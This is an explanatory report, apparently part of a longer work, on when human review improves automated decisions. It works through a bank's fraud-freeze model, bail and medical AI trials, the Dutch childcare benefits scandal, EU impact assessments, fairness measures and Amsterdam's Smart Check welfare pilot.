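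For example, suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom 800 would behave well if released without bail. Nobody knows the figure of 800, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 600 of those 800 without bail when not shown the scores, and 620 when shown them, the judge has imposed bail needlessly on 200 people in the first group and 180 in the second. The scores prevented 20 needless bail decisions, which researchers can calculate by subtracting 600 from 620, without knowing the figure of 800.

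The machine-alone option is harder to assess because the machine never made the final decision. If the score recommended release but the judge imposed bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved without bail. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range that must contain the machine's result. The range is narrower when the judge and the score mostly agree.

### Labels that copy past decisions

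The bank can investigate freezes afterwards, which gives it an advantage over a court. But if it treats its analysts' past verdicts as the truth, it will measure agreement with the analysts instead of success at finding fraud. Suppose the analysts had always been too suspicious of first payments abroad. A model that copied this habit would score well, while a better model would be marked wrong each time it cleared an innocent customer the analysts had flagged. The analysts would look almost perfect because they would be scored against their own verdicts.

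Court records have a similar weakness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many studies measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, although many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on police resources. They have more confidence in studies of missed court dates. For the bank, a theft that the customer confirms is better evidence than an analyst's verdict. The bank should also investigate a random sample of both frozen and open accounts, using staff who haven't seen the model's scores.

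Even a correct label can make a person's judgment look less accurate than it is. If an analyst suspects fraud but, out of mercy, leaves a hospital patient's account open for a day, the comparison will count any theft as the analyst's mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying bail, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing is much harder to study this way because judges also consider punishment and deterrence.

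### Rare disasters

Suppose a typical wrongful freeze does €500 of harm, but one in 500 does €100,000 because a small firm can't pay its staff and loses its main contract. The average harm is then about €700. A test with 100 wrongful freezes has an 82% chance of including none of these severe cases (0.998¹⁰⁰), so the bank would probably conclude that the average was €500.

A larger test would help, but the bank should also look for disasters directly. It could read old complaints and try the model on invented cases, such as a firm's account on payday.

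A model can also make the same error in many cases at once. If a payroll company changes the format of its payments, the model might freeze thousands of workers' accounts on the same morning. Seven analysts working through a queue could make the same mistake, but they would freeze far fewer accounts before somebody noticed. A comparison based on a year without such a change would not reveal this difference.

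### When joint decisions win

In experiments, a human and a machine together have not, on average, done better than the better of the two alone, though many people expect them to. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

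The analysis combined different kinds of test using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in scores. On this measure, human-AI combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the human and the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average joint result is at about the 41st percentile of the better option's results.

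The average combines gains and losses that depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate this. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

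"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because an organisation has to know in advance which one is better. In a small experiment, picking the higher of two noisy scores also tends to exaggerate how good that option is. But this exaggeration can't easily explain why the combination gains in one situation and loses in the other.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage,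 so some of the data may be wrong, but the close match with the earlier analysis makes the overall finding more credible.

### Trials in medicine, courts and hiring

Several medical studies have the three-way design the bank needs. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, and the researchers also tested GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI system first assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) tested 81 orthopaedic doctors on 307 patients' cases. *RareLens* (2026) measured how often doctors and an AI system handled rare diseases successfully from start to finish.

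| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 trial | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* | 56.2–65.4% | 72.7–76.0% | 80.0% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

AI alone had the highest score in all four, although in the trial with 70 clinicians its lead over the joint decisions was not statistically significant. In the orthopaedic study, the least experienced doctors with AI help outscored unassisted experts by 7.3 percentage points. A hospital that measured only this improvement would conclude that the combination worked very well, and would not notice that the AI scored higher without its doctors.

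These results undermine the assumption that a doctor's final check makes a diagnosis more accurate, but they don't show that hospitals should remove doctors from diagnosis. In the GPT-4 trial, for example, the written cases already contained the relevant facts, which a doctor normally has to get by questioning and examining the patient.

The best evidence on joint decisions by humans and AI in real care comes from breast screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or AI-supported screening, in which AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

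In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether radiologists using AI do better than AI alone. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

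The Wisconsin trial found little benefit from giving a judge AI advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from its interim data. The judge disagreed with the score's recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it, but seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, and so would following Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same information.

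The Wisconsin trial and the New York study, whose results look opposite, evaluated very different machines. The Wisconsin score is a simple formula based on age and eight or so facts about criminal history, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a far more flexible model. Llama 3 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The Wisconsin trial is therefore good evidence about that score and that court, but weak evidence about what a current system could do.

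There is less evidence on hiring. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The correct answers came from the applicants' scores on an international skills test, so they didn't depend on another recruiter's opinion. But mathematical ability is only a small part of what an employer looks for, and one experiment can't settle whether recruiters improve on AI.

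### What the human has to add

A reviewer can improve on a good machine by using information the machine lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study in which Angelova and colleagues examined 62 judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Some judges did better than the algorithm and seemed to make good use of details missing from its data, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address predicted little. The bank's analysts have a similar opportunity if they can phone the customer, but not if they only reread the data behind the score.

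In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better joint results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as in the Swedish screening trial. They caution that these comparisons don't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

People can also add an independent opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their decision stands; otherwise a second person decides, also without AI advice. The researchers simulated this by combining more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from 10 datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake news. In every dataset, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

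Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, each person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure gives the right answer in three situations:

- The AI and the first person are both right: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.
- The AI is right, the first person is wrong and the second is right: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 14.4%.
- The AI is wrong and both people are right: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4%.

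The total is 92.8%, which beats the AI alone. If each person is right only 70% of the time, the total falls to 86.8%, and the AI would do better alone. The break-even point is 75%, but in practice people often have trouble with the same cases as the AI, so they would probably need to be right more often than that. In the datasets, the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary AI advice. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

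### Pricing the bank's mistakes

The bank can choose between its three options by estimating the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a missed fraud costs €2,000 and a wrongful freeze does €500 of harm. (The thefts in the earlier threshold example averaged only €500, but those were borderline cases.) A review costs €10, for 15 minutes of an analyst's time at €40 an hour.

| Option | Missed frauds | Wrongful freezes | Reviews | Total |
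| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff alone | €2.00 million | €2.25 million | €0.50 million | €4.75 million |
| Model alone | €1.00 million | €1.80 million | €0 | €2.80 million |
| Model with review | €1.90 million | €1.08 million | €0.08 million | €3.06 million |

The model alone is now the best option, although it makes almost 1,000 more mistakes than the model with review. A missed fraud costs four times as much as a wrongful freeze, so review is worthwhile only if reviewers prevent more than four wrongful freezes for every fraud they let through, and they prevent 3.2 (1,440 ÷ 450).

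The result depends heavily on the €500. Review prevents 1,440 wrongful freezes, but it also lets through 450 more frauds, which cost €900,000, and takes €81,000 of staff time. If *h* is the harm from one wrongful freeze, review pays for itself when:

1,440 × *h* > €900,000 + €81,000

This is true when *h* is above about €681 (€981,000 ÷ 1,440). At €700, the average including the rare disasters, review would save the bank and its customers a combined €27,000 a year. At €500, it would cost them a net €261,000 a year.

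Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated similar limits for bail. If the aim was to prevent missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly preferable to the score alone when an unnecessary bail decision was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. If the aim was to prevent new violent crime, the judge alone was clearly preferable when an unnecessary bail decision was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a crime. Below these limits the data didn't clearly favour either, so someone who considered a violent crime ten times as bad as an unnecessary bail decision could not use the trial to choose between the judge and the score.

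Setting this price, like choosing the threshold earlier, is a value judgement that people have to make. Testing can show how long customers go without money, how many miss a rent payment and what fees they pay, but not how much these harms matter. Asking customers what they would pay to avoid a freeze doesn't settle that question, because a wealthy customer might offer €1,000 to avoid an inconvenience while a poor customer could offer very little to avoid hardship.

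The directors could consult customers, approve a price before they see which option comes out better, and publish it with their reasons. They should also repeat the calculation with a range of prices. If the better option changes between €500 and €700, as it does here, they shouldn't claim that either choice follows from the data.

The bank could also have analysts review only the 4,050 proposed freezes with the lowest scores, where the model is least certain. If they overturned 1,200 wrongful freezes and 150 correct ones, they would prevent €600,000 of harm to customers, at a cost of €300,000 in missed frauds and €40,500 in staff time. The total would fall to about €2.54 million, lower than with either the model alone or full review. The bank would have to test whether its analysts do better on these cases.

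### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts a wrongful freeze as equally bad whoever suffers it, so it can't show whether one group of customers bears most of the harm. It also gives no value to having a person consider the case, and it leaves out the law, which might prohibit the option that comes out best.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewed freeze always takes effect before the money leaves. If thieves emptied 200 more accounts while analysts were deciding, the cost of review would rise by another €400,000. Freezing first and reviewing afterwards would avoid these losses, but customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen would still suffer harm until an analyst lifted the freeze.

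The error rates will change as thieves learn what the model misses and as analysts get used to working with it. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After they began using AI routinely, they found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. This was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the fall. But if the same happened to the bank's analysts and the bank had to switch the model off, they would miss more than 1,000 frauds a year.

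## Assessing effects on rights and fairness

In the bank's test, human review cut wrongful freezes from 3,600 to 2,160 a year. Those totals don't show which customers still lose access to their money or what happens to them afterwards. An impact assessment is a written study of such questions that an organisation does before it uses a system. The Dutch tax authorities did not assess the effects on human rights before they began scoring parents for fraud risk in 2013.

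### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. The tax authorities pay the benefit in advance and work out the exact amount later, so parents sometimes have to pay money back. In 2013 the authorities adopted a self-learning algorithm that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how they used it.

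One of the algorithm's risk factors was citizenship, and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. When the algorithm selected a family, the authorities suspended its payments and a civil servant reviewed the file. The civil servant couldn't see what information had produced the score. Officials asked parents for more evidence of their entitlement but often refused to tell them what was missing.

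A missing signature or a late payment to the nursery was enough for the authorities to demand back everything a family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed without checking that there was intent or gross negligence, and refused repayment in instalments. Poorer parents had received larger benefits, so they often owed more. Some families lost their homes, and some parents divorced. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave them a reason to demand repayment even when an accusation was wrong.

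The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of data on dual nationality, according to a press article included in testimony to the Maryland General Assembly.

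The algorithm caused only part of the harm, and Amnesty International doesn't claim otherwise. The repayment rules would have ruined families even if officials had picked them at random. But the algorithm helped determine which families faced those rules, and it singled out people without Dutch citizenship. An assessment of the algorithm's accuracy alone would have missed what the authorities did to people after it gave them a high score.

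The government has also struggled to identify the victims. The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each received €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The mistake therefore cost at least €600 million, and it delayed help for the real victims. The legal consequences are still growing. In December, three members of parliament questioned the government about a court ruling that the state is liable for harm to an affected parent's children (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

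### Steps in an assessment

The bank could assess its automatic freezes in seven steps, ideally before it buys the model:

1. State the purpose precisely enough that the project could fail to achieve it. "Reducing fraud" is too vague, but the bank can test whether the model stops thieves from emptying accounts before an analyst opens the case.
2. List the people affected, including those who aren't customers. A freeze can harm a customer's children, or the staff of a small firm that can't pay wages. The bank should talk to some of these people, who may know of consequences that its data team doesn't.
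3. Identify the rights at stake and how the system could interfere with each one. For a freeze, these include property, privacy, equal treatment and the right to an effective remedy.
4. Estimate the severity and the likelihood of each harm separately. If one wrongful freeze in 500 is disastrous, 3,600 wrongful freezes mean about seven disasters a year. A single average score would hide them among thousands of minor harms.
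5. Compare the alternatives, including the current process and less intrusive measures, such as holding one payment instead of freezing the account.
6. Choose safeguards, make someone responsible for each, and estimate the risks again. A telephone line for reopening accounts does little for a customer stranded at midnight if it closes at five.
7. Get approval from someone who has the power to refuse and who didn't build or buy the system. Record any objections, and set a date for the next assessment.

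The bank should also decide at the start which findings would end the project. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on the model will be judging whether its problems are serious enough to abandon it. The bank should stop if a serious harm remains likely after every practicable safeguard, or if a less harmful method would achieve the purpose about as well. It should also stop if the model depends on treating people unequally without a lawful justification, however much money it saves. The Dutch tax authorities could have found this last problem in the third step by reading the list of risk factors.

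### Two assessments in EU law

EU law has two overlapping assessments. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to use personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template* gives large-scale profiling and automated decision-making as examples. This assessment covers people's rights and freedoms in general, so the bank has to consider discrimination as well as privacy.

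Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry out the assessment, except for critical infrastructure systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). The requirement also applies to any deployer that uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

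| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must do it | Any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, if the risk is likely to be high | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance |
| When | Before using the data, with a review if the risk changes | Before first using the system, from 2 December 2027, with updates if the facts change |
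| Main contents | The planned use and its purpose, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, who is affected, the risks, human oversight, and what happens if harm occurs |
| What the authorities receive | A request for advice, if a high risk would remain despite the safeguards | The results, in a completed template, with limited exceptions |

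An organisation that has to do both a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment can reuse its work. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the fundamental rights assessment complements the data protection one where they overlap. But activeMind.legal points out that neither replaces the other.

The bank needs a data protection assessment for its fraud model, because the model evaluates customers automatically and can cut them off from their money. It doesn't need a fundamental rights assessment for that model, because fraud detection falls outside the high-risk class. For its loan model, the bank needs both. The rules for hiring are less consistent. A public hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants must assess the effects on fundamental rights, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software normally doesn't have to, although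 a biased ranking would harm the applicants just as much.

### Three measures of fairness

To assess equal treatment, the bank has to decide what to equalise. Each account the model classifies falls into one of four categories: a correct freeze (true positive, TP), a wrongful freeze (false positive, FP), a missed fraud (false negative, FN) or an innocent account left open (true negative, TN). The most common measures of fairness compare the numbers in these categories between groups.

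- Equal selection rates: the model freezes the same share of each group's flagged accounts. The rate is (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Equal error rates: the model freezes the same share of innocent customers in each group, FP ÷ (FP + TN), and misses the same share of frauds, FN ÷ (FN + TP).
- Calibration: accounts with the same score are equally likely to be fraudulent, whichever group the customer belongs to. If the model's only outputs are "freeze" and "leave open", the share of freezes that are correct, TP ÷ (TP + FP), must be the same in each group.

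Suppose the bank divides the year's 50,000 flagged accounts into groups X and Y, such as customers born in the country and customers born abroad. The base rate, meaning the share of accounts that are fraudulent, is higher in group Y. The model catches 90% of the frauds in each group.

| | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged accounts | 39,000 | 11,000 |
| Fraudulent accounts (base rate) | 3,000 (7.7%) | 2,000 (18.2%) |
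| Correct freezes | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Wrongful freezes | 2,520 | 1,080 |
| Selection rate | 13.4% | 26.2% |
| Innocent customers wrongly frozen | 7% | 12% |
| Freezes that are correct | 51.7% | 62.5% |

An innocent customer in group Y is much more likely than one in group X to have an account frozen, but a freeze in group Y is also more likely to be correct than one in group X. Both figures are accurate, so a critic could cite the first to argue that the model is biased against group Y, while the software firm could cite the second to argue that the model is, if anything, too lenient towards that group.

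Now suppose the firm improves the model so that it wrongly freezes only 7% of innocent customers in group Y, or 630 people, and still catches 90% of the frauds. Error rates are now equal, but 74.1% of group Y's freezes are correct (1,800 ÷ 2,430), against 51.7% in group X. The gap on this measure has doubled. Selection rates still differ, at 22.1% in group Y and 13.4% in group X.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict unless the model becomes perfect. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of frauds caught and *f* the share of innocent customers wrongly frozen, then:

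share of freezes that are correct = *t* × *p* ÷ (*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the group with the higher *p* must have a higher share of correct freezes, because it has more frauds for every innocent customer. Its selection rate, *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), must also be higher if *t* is greater than *f*. A perfect model, with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, would have equal error rates and calibration, but would still freeze 18.2% of group Y's flagged accounts and 7.7% of group X's. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved in 2016 that calibration and equal error rates also conflict for scores with many levels, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

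The bank therefore has to choose which measure matters most, and the harm it wants to prevent is a good guide. A wrongful freeze hurts innocent people, so the share of innocent customers whose accounts are frozen should come first. Calibration matters more to an analyst who reads the scores, because a score of 70 should mean the same likelihood of fraud in group X as in group Y. Equal selection rates are most useful when the bank can't trust its record of who committed fraud. If investigators have always looked harder at group Y, they will have found more fraud there, which may explain part of the difference in base rates.

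### Who benefits from review

Analysts' review makes the bank's model less harmful to both groups, but it helps them unequally.

| | Group X | Group Y | Rate in Y ÷ rate in X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent customers | 36,000 | 9,000 | |
| Wrongly frozen by the model | 2,520 (7%) | 1,080 (12%) | 1.7 |
| Overturned by analysts | 1,134 | 306 | |
| Still wrongly frozen | 1,386 (3.85%) | 774 (8.6%) | 2.2 |

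Before review, an innocent customer in group Y was 1.7 times as likely as one in group X to suffer a wrongful freeze, and after review the ratio is 2.2. Review would seem to make discrimination worse if the bank reported only this ratio, but to reduce it slightly if the bank reported only the gap in percentage points, which falls from 5 to 4.75.

The share of wrongful freezes that the analysts overturn is a more useful measure of their performance. It is 45% in group X and 28% in group Y. If they had overturned 45% in both groups, another 180 innocent customers in group Y would have kept their accounts, and the ratio would have stayed at 1.7.

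These figures don't show why the analysts did worse for group Y. The analysts may be prejudiced, these customers may be harder to reach by phone, or the analysts may be more lenient towards group X. To check for leniency, the bank should look at the 450 correct freezes the analysts overturned. If these included 351 of group X's 2,700 correct freezes (13%) and 99 of group Y's 1,800 (5.5%), the analysts would be more lenient towards group X whether or not the customer was innocent.

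Scrapping review would bring the ratio back to 1.7, but only by wrongly freezing the accounts of 306 more people in group Y and 1,134 more in group X. The bank would help group Y more by keeping review and finding out why the analysts overlook innocent customers in that group.

### Experiments on reviewers and discrimination

In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then at Harvard, asked online workers to predict defendants' risk with or without an algorithm's advice. The workers did worse than the algorithm even when they could see its predictions. Using the advice also led them to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones. The workers weren't judges, so the experiment points to a possible problem but doesn't measure what happens in court.

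The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, later ran a much larger experiment with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. To measure how well they would do as employees, the researchers had them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To measure how well they would do as borrowers, the researchers lent them money for a profitable investment and let them choose how much to pay back.

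The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left both out. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with a generic model's advice, a fair model's advice or no advice. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

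Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair models removed the bias against men but not the nationality bias. The generic models led the professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones, although the researchers had told them that relying on a generic model might lead them to discriminate.

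Even when a model rated one applicant much more highly, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. This must have reduced the effect of the generic models' preference for men, but it also reduced the effect of the fair advice. Reviewers who were good at catching discrimination would have rejected the generic advice more often than the fair advice.

The choices were worth only a few euros, and adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real hiring or lending. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that the problem could be harder to fix at work. The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. A longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni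 and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the final decisions as well as the AI. The bank would need to monitor final decisions to discover that its analysts overturn 45% of wrongful freezes in one group and 28% in the other.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating the national scandal when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Caseworkers already did this, but more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. An investigation can involve unannounced home visits and requests for bank statements, so the city wanted to carry out fewer of them and target them better.

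The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of algorithm whose workings are fairly easy to follow. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. According to the entry, after the model flagged a case, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

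But the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn the investigators' mistakes. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the results, using group totals that the city calculated. The first version conflicted with itself in the same way as the bank's model:

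| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The city chose the last of these measures because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The aim is sensible, but the measure can understate the risk to innocent people. If two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 members wrongly flagged, the burden looks equal. But if 900 people in the first group are innocent and only 500 in the second, an innocent person's risk is 11% in the first and 20% in the second. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among people who needed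 no investigation, they were about 70% more likely.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training cases. For applicants with non-Western nationalities, it gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to cases that had not. It did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. This almost removed the gap between the two groups on the city's measure, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the correction had not targeted.

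The city then tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

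The model had learned from data in which far more people deserved investigation than in real life, so its threshold was probably too low, which would explain the excess of investigations. A higher threshold could have fixed this. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, since there were fairly few wrongful flags in each group among the 1,600 applications.

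The pilot doesn't show that caseworkers are fairer than the model. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The city's earlier tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center that ending it was also "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has biases of its own. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

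### The objection that assessments become paperwork

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thought the city had used every tool responsible-AI experts recommend and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". De Zwart doubted that a government should judge people by statistics about others' past behaviour at all. If that is the real question, officials can spend their time on bias tests and risk tables without answering it.

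Amsterdam's treatment of its critics supports this objection. The Participation Council, a committee that included benefits recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Elected councillors heard about Smart Check only after years of work, in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. The public register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations among the model's advantages, although the pilot found otherwise.

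Article 27 could encourage the same habit. Deployers do their own assessments and send the authorities a completed template. The EU's AI Office must develop a questionnaire for this, "including through an automated tool". Deployers don't need approval before they start using the system, so a bank could fill in every field for its loan model and file the results without changing anything.

The best reply is that Amsterdam's checks changed the outcome. The city found bias in the first model before it affected anyone, limited the pilot to a few months, judged it on fairness and effectiveness, and stopped it when it failed on both. The national tax authorities assessed nothing beforehand and wrongly accused parents for years. Some applicants in Amsterdam probably went through needless investigations, but far fewer than if the city had introduced the model permanently without testing it.

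Human rights assessments should be able to stop a project, which a completed template alone can't do. Amnesty International recommends making these assessments binding for public bodies and repeating them during design, development, use and evaluation. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism went further. It recommended a temporary halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The commission's chair, Joyce Sylvester, wants the government to show that profiling works and does no harm. The commission also complained that politicians debate each scandal separately and rarely ask whether profiling is an appropriate method.

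## Designing the reviewer's role

A bank that has assessed the effects of its account freezes will probably choose human review as a safeguard, and must then decide what the reviewer should do. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that policymakers who want a person in the decision process rarely explain that person's role. They distinguish nine roles, each of which would need something different at the bank.

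| Role | Purpose | What the bank would have to provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Catch errors and bias, and adapt general rules to unusual cases | Evidence the model lacks, and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A way to stop the model, and enough practice to work without it |
| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into why the model proposed the freeze |
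| Dignity | Treat the customer as a person | Contact with the customer, and time to listen |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Real control over the final decision |
| Stand-in | Show that the bank has done something about the risk | Only someone's presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A delay that the model can't skip |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | A job |
| Interface | Help customers deal with the system | Someone who knows the system and explains it well |

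One person can fill several roles, but a design that suits one role may be useless for another. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome. A person who gives reasons has to understand the model's output but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change it. Someone without that power could tell a customer why an account was closed but couldn't reopen it.

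An organisation may also want a person mainly for appearances. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. A bank could therefore make its freezes more acceptable by having an employee announce them, even if that employee contributed nothing to the decision.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee good corrections either. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check and, if nobody replied, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of the fully automatic accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much reviewers helped. After a lawsuit, the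 state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding, but with 44% of reviewed accusations wrong, the review process also needs to improve.

The bank mainly wants its reviewers to stop wrongful freezes before they do harm, which is a correcting role.

### Gates and switches

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands in relation to a system. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead propose a causal test based on whether the system would still produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it wouldn't, the person is a necessary link, which they compare to a gate. They compare a person who could stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead to a switch.

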